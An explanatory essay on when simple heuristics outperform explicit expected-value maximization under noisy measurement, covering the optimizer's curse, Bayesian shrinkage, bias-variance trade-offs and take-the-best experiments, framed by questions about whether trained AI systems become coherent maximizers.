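# When heuristics beat explicit maximization under noisy measurement, and what this implies for trained AI systems

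## What is being compared, and what counts as noise?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice in economics and statistics. In this theory, a rational chooser weighs the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities and picks the option with the highest total. Research on bounded rationality, which grew out of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s, studies how people, animals and machines choose well without doing this full calculation. Much of it concerns heuristics, which are simple rules that leave out part of the available information.

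*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews cases in which a rule that ignored information predicted better than methods that used it, and would have done so even if gathering and processing information took no effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton call this a less-is-more effect. It contradicts what most researchers had long assumed, that heuristics save effort but lose some accuracy. Less-is-more effects could matter for artificial intelligence because training keeps whatever ways of choosing score well, while some influential arguments describe advanced AI as a consistent maximizer.

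### One post, two applicants

Suppose a firm has one post to fill and two applicants, Anna and Ben. Its past applicants' true ability at the job averaged 50 points, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10. Anna scored 64 on a day-long work trial, where scores typically differ from true ability by about 5 points. Ben, who lives abroad, scored 70 on a twenty-minute online test, where they typically differ by about 15.

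An explicit maximizer is a decision procedure that estimates the value of every option and picks the one with the highest estimate. The simplest version, a naive maximizer, takes the estimates at face value, so if Ben's is 70 and the other candidate's is 64, Ben gets the job. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a naive maximizer should expect disappointment on average, because the highest estimate tends to be an overestimate.

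A noise-aware maximizer also picks the highest number, but corrects the numbers first. Smith and Winkler's own remedy, which the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length, starts from a prior: what one would believe about the options before seeing any estimate. The analyst then describes how accurate each estimate is, combines the two by Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by the result. If ability and test error both follow bell curves, the correction comes down to a single fraction. Of each score's distance from the average, keep the share

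variance of true ability / (variance of true ability + variance of the error)

where the variance is the standard deviation squared. For Anna the share is 100/125, or 0.8, so her 14 points above the average shrink to 11.2 and her corrected estimate is 61.2. For Ben it is 100/325, about 0.31. His 20 points shrink to roughly 6, which leaves him at 56.2, and Anna gets the job. The correction changed the choice only because the two scores differ in reliability. Had both applicants taken the same test, both scores would have shrunk by the same fraction and Ben would still be ahead.

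A heuristic policy is a fixed, simple rule for choosing that deliberately leaves out some available information or computation. This firm might hire whoever has done the same job before, and look at the scores only to break a tie. Whether that beats the Bayesian correction depends on how well experience predicts performance in this line of work, which can't be determined from the two scores. Luan, Reb and Gigerenzer (2019), in *Ecological Rationality*, used personnel selection to argue that managers facing uncertainty can decide better with such rules than by searching exhaustively through the information.

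### Satisficing, and Simon's reason for it

The best-known heuristic policy arose from a different concern. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes someone selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller takes the first offer that meets this "aspiration level", which falls if good offers turn out to be scarce and rises if they are plentiful. Simon later called this satisficing. The hiring firm would be satisficing if it saw applicants in the order they applied and took the first to score at least 60.

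Simon's reason was the limits of the chooser. Maximizing requires a definite pay-off for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those pay-offs, and usually their probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations, or could do them, in choices of any complexity. In the house sale, for example, Simon showed in an appendix that the best acceptance price for each day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day and setting the best prices from then on. To calculate it, the seller needs virtually complete information about the distribution of future offers. Maximizing is even harder in chess. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position open up about 10²⁴ legal variations, and found that looking for a clearly good line instead of the best one cut the number worth examining to fewer than 100.

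This argument supports satisficing as a way to save effort when knowledge and computing power are scarce. It doesn't apply to a chooser with plenty of both. The less-is-more claim is stronger because it implies that even such a chooser has a reason to discard information. It therefore needs a different argument, which depends on where the errors come from.

### Four sources of error

Measurement noise is random error in the observed value of an option. Ben might have scored 55 or 80 on another morning. Averaging repeated measurements reduces this error. If Ben took the online test nine independent times, his average score would have a typical error of 5 points instead of 15, the same as Anna's work trial.

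Estimation error, by contrast, affects the quantities that a chooser has to infer from a limited sample. The Bayesian correction used an average of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and two error sizes, and the firm had to estimate all four from past cases. Errors in these estimates can change the choice. If true ability had a standard deviation of more than about 21 points, the same formula would favour Ben. A firm with few past applicants knows that figure only roughly, so it could apply the correction correctly and still hire the applicant with the worse prospects. More past cases would improve the estimates but would not make Ben's score more accurate.

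Noise can also arise inside the computation, so that the same inputs give different answers on different occasions. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, distinguish this from sensory noise, which comes before the computation, and response noise, which comes after it (pressing the wrong key, for instance). Choices between gambles involve little sensory noise, because the amounts and odds are printed. In the studies they review, when people faced the same two gambles a second time, and the gambles had similar expected value, they reversed their preference on about a quarter of trials. Response noise cannot explain all of these reversals, because inconsistent choices fell to about 2 percent in one study and 5 percent in another when one gamble was at least as good as the other in every respect. In a further experiment, on combining several uncertain cues, two thirds of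 the noise in people's behaviour came from randomness in the inference itself.

People seem to be bad at noticing this kind of noise. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) showed volunteers eight striped patches and asked which way the patches tilted on average. Accuracy fell by about 12 percent when the patches were faint and hard to see, and by about the same amount when their tilts differed widely and were hard to average. On some trials the volunteers also had a hint that was right three times in four. A good Bayesian relies on such a hint more when the other evidence is less reliable. The volunteers did this when the patches were faint, but when the tilts differed widely they relied on the hint less than in the easy condition. They were also more confident than with faint patches, although they made about as many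 mistakes. A person can therefore be a noise-aware maximizer about noise in what they see and close to a naive one about noise that arises when they combine it.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the true goal. If the online test rewards speed but the job rewards care, Ben could take the test a hundred times and his average score would be a precise estimate of the wrong quality. This error need not be random, so it isn't noise. Bayes' rule can correct for it, but only if someone knows how the test differs from the job.

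### Bias, variance and what is left over

To explain how ignoring information could ever help, Gigerenzer and Brighton use a standard decomposition from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Error here means the average squared miss. If the firm learned its prediction rule many times, each time from a fresh sample of past applicants, the bias would be the gap between the average prediction and the truth, and the variance would measure how far the individual predictions scatter around that average. The noise term is irreducible even for the best rule, because two people with identical files will not do equally well. Because misses are squared, a rule that always guesses 3 points too low adds 9 to the error, while a rule that is right on average but typically swings 5 points either way adds 25.

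Gigerenzer and Brighton invented a place whose temperature over the year follows a cubic curve, drew samples of 30 noisy readings from it, and fitted polynomials of increasing degree. Straight lines and parabolas were biased because neither can take the shape of a cubic. Polynomials of degree three and above were unbiased, but their predictions got worse as the degree increased, because the more flexible curves fitted the noise in each sample. The parabola has the wrong shape, but it predicted better than a tenth-degree polynomial that could have matched the true curve exactly.

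The four sources of error contribute to different terms of this sum. Measurement noise in Ben's score belongs mostly to the irreducible term, because no rule based on the same file can remove it. Estimation error adds variance, as does noise inside the computation, which makes the answer differ from run to run. Aiming a rule at a proxy adds bias.

A flexible method can usually imitate a simple one, so a heuristic has no advantage in bias and has to win on variance, as Gigerenzer and Brighton say of the heuristic they study most closely. Noisy scores alone are not enough for a heuristic to win. A noise-aware maximizer that knew the average, the spread and the error sizes exactly, and made no calculation mistakes, could not do worse on average than a rule that used less of the same information.

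### Coherent choices and what produces them

The comparison so far has been between procedures, but the claims about AI concern the pattern of a system's choices. A coherent maximizer is an agent whose choices, taken together, are consistent with maximizing the expected value of a single utility function, whatever computation produces them.

Four requirements make this precise. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent who prefers Anna to Ben, and Ben to a third applicant, Cara, also prefers Anna to Cara. They are independent of irrelevant options if adding Cara to the shortlist never reverses the agent's preference between Anna and Ben. They are consistent across gambles if an agent who prefers Anna to Ben also prefers a coin flip between Anna and Cara to one between Ben and Cara, since the gambles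 differ only in whether they include Anna or Ben.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out the theorem behind the definition, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Take an agent whose preferences are complete, transitive and consistent across gambles, and add a technical condition that rules out preferring one thing infinitely more than another. Then there is a number u(x) for every outcome x such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the larger value of

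V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where the p's are the probabilities of the outcomes. Independence of irrelevant options is not on the theorem's list because the theorem starts from one fixed ranking of pairs, which leaves the rest of the menu no way to matter.

The requirements are not equally compelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls completeness "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality". It also stresses that the axioms govern preferences at a single moment. A manager who picks Anna on Monday and Ben on Tuesday may have changed their mind, so reversals over time are weak evidence of incoherence.

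Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses a pizza example to show why an agent should care about having consistent preferences. Someone prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a mushroom slice, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. They end up with the original slice and a penny less, which is strictly worse than keeping the slice. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems.

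The argument leaves open how the agent makes its decisions. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If the administrator succeeds, the spending will look as if it put one consistent price on a life, except where an item is too large for the budget. The administrator may find the idea of such a price repugnant, and may only have moved money around until no more lives could be saved. Similarly, an outfielder runs to the right spot as if solving differential equations, but in the experiments Gigerenzer and Brighton describe, players rely on simpler rules. If the ball is already high in the air, a player only needs to watch it and adjust their running speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant.

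Finding rules of thumb inside a system doesn't show that its choices are incoherent. A manager who always hires the applicant with the most years of experience is following a rule of thumb, but ranks every pair of applicants consistently and looks from outside like someone maximizing experience. Incoherent choices also don't show that nothing inside a system is maximizing, because an explicit maximizer that makes a new arithmetic error in each comparison may choose Anna over Ben, Ben over Cara and Cara over Anna.

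The argument to be tested is that AI systems trained under noise will tend not to be coherent maximizers, because noise favours heuristics over explicit maximization and training favours whatever performs well.

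## When does picking the highest estimate lead to worse choices?

Because of the optimizer's curse, the option with the highest estimate tends to fall short of that estimate, but it may still have been the right one to pick. Overestimating an option's value doesn't by itself make the outcome worse. A heuristic policy can outperform a naive maximizer only if the maximizer makes worse choices than the measurements allow.

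### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler start with three options, each with a true value of 0. The estimates are right on average and have independent bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who takes it at face value expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. With 30 options the gap is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

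The curse doesn't depend on bell curves, or on the options being equally good. A blog post, *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), proves this in a few lines. Call the option with the highest estimate k and the truly best option m. Then

true value of k − estimate of k ≤ true value of m − estimate of m

because k has at least as high an estimate as m and at most as high a true value. The right-hand side averages zero, since m is the same option however the noise falls and its estimate is right on average. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or less. It averages exactly zero only if noise never puts another option on top.

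People who study company investment described this pattern long before it got its current name. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) credits *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates* (Brown, 1974) with an early version of the argument that estimates for adopted projects will look too optimistic because firms reject projects with low estimates. The term "postdecision surprise", for the gap between result and estimate, goes back to *Decision making and postdecision surprises* (Harrison and March, 1984). Rasmusen also cites a survey in which 80 percent of financial officers at large American firms thought that revenue forecasts for proposed projects were overstated, and most of those officers blamed deliberate exaggeration or inexperience. Selection would make adopted projects fall short of their forecasts even if every forecaster were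 honest and skilled.

Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values evenly apart to see how much of the curse remains when one option really is better. A simulation error made the figures in their original article wrong. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) shows that the overestimate is larger than they first reported and shrinks more slowly as the separation grows. At a separation of 1.0, it is 0.54 rather than 0.22.

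| Separation between true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The size of the overestimate doesn't reliably indicate how much value the chooser loses. The overestimate is largest in the top row, where a wrong choice is impossible because the options are equally good. At a separation of 0.2, the choice is wrong 58 percent of the time, but a wrong choice loses at most 0.4. At 1.0, only 27 percent of choices are wrong, but each loses either 1 or 2, so the average loss is higher even though the overestimate has shrunk by a third.

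### Disappointment without a worse choice

Statisticians call the value lost by not picking the truly best option regret. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect it to the curse with a simple identity:

(estimate of chosen − true value of chosen) − (estimate of chosen − true value of best) = regret

Regret depends only on which option the chooser picks, so a correction that lowers every estimate but leaves the same option on top makes the forecast more accurate without reducing regret.

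Some corrections make the choice worse. One way to get an unbiased forecast is to split the data, pick the winner using one part, and estimate its value from the other. This prevents the luck that helped an option win from inflating its forecast, but it leaves less data for picking the winner. Berman and colleagues simulated tests of competing treatments, such as two versions of a web page. The treatments' outcomes were equally variable. A refined form of data splitting gave the least biased forecasts when the treatments were similar, but the uncorrected averages gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed at all.

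The statistician Andrew Gelman (July 2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, makes the same distinction: the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, and the decisions themselves needn't be bad. Gelman's example is a plan that covers several possible situations, with a choice between two options in each. The planner can make the best choice the evidence allows in every situation and still overstate the value of the whole plan by adding up the winning estimates. (If those inflated values feed into further choices, as in planning several steps ahead, they can do more harm.)

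Gelman's point is right when the same correction applies to all the estimates. Knowing where the correction comes from helps show when it does.

### Deriving the correction

Suppose true values follow a bell curve with mean m and variance τ², and a measurement x equals the true value plus bell-curve noise with variance σ². Before the measurement, the probability of a true value v is proportional to

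exp(−(v − m)² / 2τ²)

and the probability of measuring x, if the true value is v, is proportional to

exp(−(x − v)² / 2σ²)

Bayes' rule multiplies the two. The exponents add up to another quadratic in v, so the result is again a bell curve, and its mean is at its peak. At the peak the pull towards the prior average balances the pull towards the measurement:

(v − m) / τ² = (x − v) / σ²

Solving for v gives the corrected estimate:

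corrected estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (x − m)

This is the fraction that lowered Anna's 64 to 61.2 and Ben's 70 to 56.2. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage because it pulls an estimate towards the prior average, more strongly when the estimate is noisier.

Choosing by the corrected estimates removes the disappointment. Each corrected estimate is the average true value of its option given the measurements, and this remains so when the option is picked for having the highest one. Choosing this way also gives the best choices available from those measurements, because the option with the highest corrected estimate has the highest expected true value. Both results assume that the chooser's prior matches the distribution the options come from and that the chooser has judged the noise correctly.

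If every option has the same m, τ² and σ², as when both applicants take the same test, the fraction is the same for all of them and the order can't change. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (Coey and Hung, 2022) points out that with equal bell-curve noise, a higher measurement always means a higher corrected estimate, even if the shared prior isn't a bell curve. The shape of the noise does matter, because if errors are occasionally enormous, an extremely high measurement can be more suspicious than a moderately high one.

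When the estimates are equally noisy, picking the highest one still leads to mistakes, but nobody could have avoided them with the same information. A heuristic that ignores some of the measurements therefore can't do better.

### What changes the ranking

The most common reason for a change in the ranking is unequal noise. Averages based on few cases vary more, so when hospitals are ranked by their results, small ones tend to fill both ends of the list. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, includes this among the patterns that follow from picking the top of a ranking with unequal errors. A naive maximizer will too often pick a small hospital that was lucky. Shrinkage has the opposite effect, and *Making the cut* (2013) notes that ranking by corrected estimates favours units with small variance. A superb but badly measured hospital may therefore miss the top. That is the right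 outcome for someone who wants the highest expected value, since nothing in the data separates the superb hospital from the lucky ones.

An extreme case is a choice between something familiar and something new. In Rasmusen's model, a manager knows that the current policy earns 100. New policies earn 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and staff can estimate a new policy's earnings with a typical error of 15. The correction halves an estimate's distance from 90, so a new policy needs an estimate of 110 before it is expected to match the current one. If the typical error were 40, it would need an estimate of 171. A manager who requires such a margin is maximizing expected profit, though they may look timid. If the current policy's value were just as uncertain as the new one's, there would be no reason for the extra caution.

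Rasmusen suggests that a manager who knows none of this could still find the right margin by trial and error, raising it until the adopted policies really did beat the ones they replaced. The resulting rule of thumb, "only switch if the new policy looks much better", gives the same decisions here as Bayes' rule.

A similar problem can arise in charitable giving. In a discussion of the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, a commenter suggests that choices will go predictably wrong only if the reliability of the estimates varies enough between options. The commenter worries that it varies enough when donors compare very different causes, since the value of AI safety research is much less certain than the short-term benefit of giving poor people cash.

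Unequal priors can reverse a ranking even when the noise is the same. Suppose Anna and Ben take the same test, which has a typical error of 10 points. True ability also has a standard deviation of 10 within each applicant's pool, so the correction halves each score's distance from the pool average. Anna scores 64 and comes from a pool that averages 50, so her corrected estimate is 57. Ben scores 62, but he finished a training course whose graduates average 60, so his corrected estimate is 61.

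Errors that affect several options are sometimes harmless. Arbuzov gives the example of judges in a competition who score every entrant too high by the same amount. The winner stays the same because the error cancels out when two scores are compared. But an error that affects only some options can change the winner.

Suppose one interviewer sees Anna, and another sees both Ben and Cara. Each interviewer is too harsh or too generous by a typical 10 points, and there is no other error. Ability averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Anna gets 62, Ben gets 60 and Cara gets 35. If each had met a separate interviewer, the correction would give 56, 55 and 42.5, and Anna would win. But Cara's low score suggests that the second interviewer is harsh, which means Ben is probably better than he looks. When two applicants share all their error in this way, Bayes' rule gives

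Ben's corrected distance from average = (2 × Ben's distance − Cara's distance) / 3

or (20 + 15)/3, which is about 11.7. Ben's corrected estimate is then 61.7 and he gets the job. Every individual score had the same amount of noise. The naive maximizer went wrong by ignoring what one applicant's score reveals about another's.

### A case where a simple rule wins

To see how much a naive maximizer can lose, suppose the true values of two options, A and B, come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and 2 for B. On average, picking at random would yield 0, and picking with perfect knowledge would yield 0.564.

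The remaining calculations need only one fact about normal distributions. If a normally distributed quantity has mean 0 and standard deviation s, and you replace its negative values with 0, the average becomes s/√(2π), or about 0.399 × s.

The naive maximizer picks A when A's measurement exceeds B's. The measurements have variances of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and 1 + 4 = 5, so the gap between them has a variance of 6.25 and a standard deviation of 2.5. A's true value accounts for 1 of those 6.25 units of variance, so on average 1/6.25 of any gap in A's favour is real value in A. The gap in A's favour averages 0.399 × 2.5, counting it as zero when B measures higher. A therefore contributes 0.399 × 2.5/6.25, or 0.160, to the average true value of the maximizer's choice. B contributes the same when the gap goes the other way, for a total of 0.319. The winning measurement averages 0.997, more than three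 times the average true value of the option chosen.

A heuristic policy could instead use only A's measurement, picking A if it is positive and B otherwise. A's measurement has a standard deviation of √1.25, and on average 1/1.25 of the measurement reflects A's true value, so A contributes 0.399/√1.25, or 0.357. B contributes 0, because the policy picks it without using its measurement and the average option is worth 0. The policy's expected value is therefore 0.357, which is higher than the naive maximizer's.

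The noise-aware maximizer multiplies A's measurement by 1/1.25 = 0.8 and B's by 1/5 = 0.2. The corrected estimates have variances of 0.8 and 0.2, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the larger estimate is 0.399 times that standard deviation, or 0.399. Corrected estimates are right on average, so the option the maximizer picks also has an average true value of 0.399.

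The naive and the noise-aware maximizer pick different options about 20 percent of the time. If A measures 0.5 and B measures 1.5, the naive maximizer takes B, but the corrected estimates are 0.4 and 0.3, so A is the better choice. If A measures −0.5 and B measures −1, the naive maximizer takes A, but B's bad result is so unreliable that B is the better choice. The simple rule gets both of these right. It fails when A looks mediocre and B looks excellent. With measurements of 0.1 and 2, for example, it takes A, although the corrected estimates are 0.08 and 0.4.

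The result depends on how noisy B's measurement is:

| Noise standard deviation for B | Naive maximizer | Simple rule | Noise-aware maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.357 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.357 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.319 | 0.357 | 0.399 |
| 4 | 0.187 | 0.357 | 0.370 |

In the top row, the two measurements are equally noisy, so correction gains nothing and ignoring B's measurement reduces earnings substantially. The naive maximizer earns 0.798/√(2.25 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the noise in B's measurement. This falls below the simple rule's 0.357 once s exceeds about 1.66. As s grows further, the naive maximizer's earnings fall towards 0, while the noise-aware maximizer's fall only to 0.357, because it gives B's measurement almost no weight and behaves like the simple rule.

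The rule works because whoever wrote it knew that A's measurement was the reliable one and that an average option was worth 0. The mirror-image rule, which looks only at B's measurement and takes A if that is negative, earns just 0.178. Ignoring B's measurement helped because it was unreliable and the naive maximizer gave it far too much weight.

Coey and Hung found a lasting loss of the same kind in a simulation based on real data. They took 4,677 experiments in which Upworthy, a website, had tried different headlines and pictures for its articles, estimated how the true effects were distributed, and generated artificial experiments to match. The task was to select the best tenth, and they measured loss against a Bayesian who knew the true prior. Selecting the highest raw results left a loss that did not shrink towards zero however many experiments there were. Estimating a suitably flexible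 prior from the results and ranking by corrected estimates left a loss that shrank roughly in proportion to the number of experiments. Small errors in the prior did little damage because they only affected experiments close to the cut-off, where picking the wrong one makes little difference.

### Shrinkage at Meta

Technology companies test most product changes by showing them to a random group of users and comparing the results with everyone else's. They then launch the changes that did well, so the measured benefits of launched changes tend to be too high. Researchers at Meta describe a correction in two papers titled *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a short one by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) and a fuller one by Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026).

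The ordinary formula shrinks every result by the same fraction if the noise is the same. That is too harsh on rare changes that really do have a large effect. Meta's hybrid method sets the prior average at zero and replaces the prior variance τ² with

(x² + τ²) / 4

where x is the measured effect. The larger the measured effect, the wider the prior and the weaker the shrinkage. If τ² and the noise variance are both 1, the ordinary formula halves everything. The hybrid method cuts a measured effect of 1 to 0.33 but a measured effect of 5 only to 4.33.

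The researchers tested both methods on 167 experiments that Meta had later repeated with new users, comparing each estimate with the result of the repeat. The uncorrected estimates missed by 1.280 thousandths on average (the effects are ratios between the two groups). Ordinary shrinkage lowered the average miss to 1.121, and the hybrid method lowered it to 1.012, a 21 percent improvement over the uncorrected estimates. The true improvement may be larger, because the repeats were noisy too and no correction can predict their noise. The comparison measures how well Meta can forecast an effect, not whether the company would have launched better changes.

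Both papers also explain when shrinkage is enough to correct for selection. If a company tests many changes once each and launches the winners, shrinkage with a correct prior already accounts for the selection. If it tests the same change repeatedly and keeps only the successful tests, it also has to model how it chose those tests. The hiring firm would have that problem if Ben had taken the online test five times and sent in only his best score.

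## Why can rules that ignore information predict better?

The person who wrote the rule that used only A's measurement knew in advance which measurement to trust. A chooser usually has to learn which information to trust from a limited number of past cases, for example whether experience predicts performance better than references do. Heuristics have done best against more thorough methods when the chooser has to learn this way.

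The research programme behind that record rests on ecological rationality, the idea that a rule is good or bad only in relation to an environment. "Environment" here means the statistical structure of the task: how closely each cue (a piece of information, such as years of experience) tracks the outcome, how much the cues overlap, and how many past cases there are to learn from. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore ask in which environments a given rule succeeds and in which it fails.

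No method of predicting from experience is reliable everywhere, or even optimal everywhere. *Cognitive success* traces this point back to David Hume, and researchers in formal learning theory and machine learning have since proved results of this kind. The guarantees that exist require restrictive conditions or an infinitely long run of data. So if a method predicts well from a small sample, it must be partly because its built-in assumptions suit the environment.

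### Two rules on one table

Most of the evidence concerns two rules for judging which of two options is better. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and picks the one with more. It ignores how much each cue matters. Take-the-best ignores most of the cues:

1. Rank the cues by validity. A cue's validity is the share of past pairs it got right, counting only pairs in which the two options differed on it.
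2. Go down the ranking to the first cue on which the present options differ.
3. Pick the option that this cue favours.

The firm that hires whoever has done the job before, and looks at scores only to break a tie, is using a version of take-the-best. If the cues don't separate the candidates, both rules pick at random.

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) gives a small table of five comparisons on three cues. Suppose each comparison is between two former employees of the hiring firm. A 1 favours the first person, a −1 favours the second, and a 0 means they were level. The last column shows who turned out to be better at the job.

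| Pair | Experience | References | Degree | Better employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Experience differed in four pairs and pointed to the better employee in three, so its validity is 0.75. References got four out of five right, for a validity of 0.8. The degree was right only once in three. Both rules turn such a cue around, so the lack of a degree now counts in an applicant's favour, with a validity of 0.67. (With three cases to go on, this could easily be an accident.)

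Now Anna and Ben apply. Anna has more experience, while Ben has better references and a degree. Anna wins two to one under tallying, because her experience and her lack of a degree both count in her favor. Ben gets the job under take-the-best, because it compares references first and stops there if one candidate's are better.

The standard full-information method is linear regression, which chooses the weights that bring the weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the past outcomes. On this table, without a constant term, the weights are 0.40 for experience, 0.37 for references and −0.34 for the degree. Experience gets a larger weight than references despite its lower validity, because regression adjusts each weight for the overlap between cues. Anna's total is 0.40 − 0.37 + 0.34 = 0.37, which is above zero, so she gets the job.

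But if the other employee in pair 3 had done better, references would match the outcome in all five pairs. The regression weights would become 0, 1 and 0, and Ben would get the job. Neither heuristic's answer would change, because the ranking and directions of the cues would stay the same. Changing one outcome out of five would reverse the regression's choice, which is an extreme case of variance.

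### Twenty data sets

In the 1970s, Robyn Dawes and other researchers found that equal weights predicted almost as well as regression, and sometimes better. Gigerenzer and Brighton recount that when Dawes presented this at conferences, distinguished colleagues said it was impossible. The comparison was flawed, though, because only regression had to predict cases it had not been fitted to.

Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein corrected this in 1999 with 20 data sets, ten of them from a textbook on applied regression. The tasks included judging which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate and which of two houses cost more. They now tested all the methods with cross-validation, repeatedly splitting the data, fitting each method to one part and scoring its predictions on the other.

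Regression fitted the known cases best but predicted the new ones worst. Take-the-best predicted the new cases most accurately, followed by tallying. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two methods looked up 7.7. The methods differed in accuracy by only a few percentage points, but experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

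The researchers had reduced each measurement in these tests to "above the median" or "below the median", and losing that information might have handicapped regression. But take-the-best also did well in later tests with the original measurements, even when the training sets were tiny.

Less-is-more effects also occur in business. Experienced retail managers often assume that a customer who has bought nothing for nine months will never buy again. In a 2008 study that Gigerenzer and Brighton cite, this rule was more accurate than a statistical model that used more of each customer's purchase history.

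### Stronger competitors

Beating regression is a limited achievement. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) point out in *Fast, frugal, and rational* that regression is a practical tool, not a principle of rationality like the laws of probability, and that it assumes the effects of the cues add up, which is often false. They wanted take-the-best tested against methods that don't make this assumption.

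The task was to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants, using nine yes-or-no cues such as whether the city is a state capital. The 83 cities made 6,806 pairs, counting each pair in both orders. Gigerenzer and Goldstein had used the same task in 1996 to introduce take-the-best, which they had expected to be slightly less accurate than regression. The newly tested methods were a neural network, a decision-tree program called C4.5, and two methods that compare each new pair with stored examples.

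Take-the-best did better than the other methods when they had all learned from a small share of the pairs, and slightly worse when they had learned from most of them. Chater and colleagues concluded that it performs impressively but not noticeably better than the alternatives.

But they had tested every method on all 6,806 pairs, including those it had learned from. With a large training set, the method had already seen the answers to most of the test questions, which rewards memorizing. Henry Brighton reran the contest in 2006 with cross-validation, and take-the-best beat every competitor at every sample size on the city task. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, show results for three more of the 20 data sets, on house prices, mammal lifespans and the biodiversity of the Galápagos islands. Take-the-best led at most sample sizes on those too.

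In the reanalysis, Brighton also trained the methods on a sample of cities. Chater and colleagues had trained them on a sample of pairs, so the cities in their test pairs had often appeared in other pairs during training. Parpart and colleagues later tried both procedures and found that sampling objects rather than pairs gives heuristics a small extra advantage over ordinary regression. Sampling objects would be the more realistic test for the hiring firm, since both applicants are new.

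The methods in these contests learned from very little data. The neural network had nine inputs and two hidden units, and no method had data on more than 83 cities. The results don't show how well a large network would predict after training on millions of examples.

Ridge regression, a strong competitor, was also missing. A footnote in Chater and colleagues' paper mentions simulations by Persson and Juslin on the same city task, in which ridge regression did better than take-the-best when data were scarce. Ridge regression is ordinary regression with its weights shrunk toward zero. It uses every cue but relies less on the sample's estimates of their weights.

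### How ignoring cues reduces variance

Real temperatures show the same pattern as the invented ones, in which a parabola beat a tenth-degree polynomial. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomials to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. Each additional degree brought the curve closer to the sampled days, and a twelfth-degree curve could follow the monthly ups and downs, but a fourth-degree curve predicted the other days best.

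To find out whether variance also explains the success of take-the-best, they compared it with a "greedy" version that differs in one step. Plain take-the-best ranks each cue using every past pair in which that cue differed. The greedy version picks the most valid cue, removes the pairs it decides, and repeats this with the remaining cues and pairs. This accounts for overlap between cues, but each later step has fewer pairs to learn from. In the hiring firm's table, references differed in all five pairs, so after ranking references first, the greedy version has no pairs left for ranking experience and degree.

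On the city task, this one change lowered the accuracy of take-the-best to about the level of the decision trees and other complex methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton then built two artificial environments where they knew the truth and could measure bias and variance separately.

In a binary environment, the cues are uncorrelated and their validities fall off steeply. Whole numbers written in binary have this structure. You can tell that 101100 is larger than 100111 from the first digit where they differ, because later digits can't reverse the order. Take-the-best should be ideal here, and it did have zero bias, but the greedy version still predicted better.

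This is because the ranking is hard to learn. If two such numbers differ in their first digit, that digit always identifies the larger one. The second digit is right 75 percent of the time when it differs, the third 62.5 percent, and the sixth only about 52 percent. A small sample isn't enough to reliably rank cues this close to chance. The greedy version evaluates each digit only on pairs whose earlier digits are equal, and there the next digit that differs is always right.

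Take-the-best won in the other environment, named after the psychologist Louis Guttman. This environment is like a series of exams of increasing difficulty, where anyone who passes one exam has also passed all the easier ones. If two people differ on any exam, the one who passed is stronger. Every cue is therefore right whenever it differs between two options, so the ranking of cues hardly matters. The greedy version discards cases at every step for no benefit.

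In both environments, the difference in accuracy came almost entirely from variance. Take-the-best ignores the overlap between cues, which can keep variance low. This worked on most of the natural data sets but failed in the binary environment, even though the rule could represent the truth exactly there.

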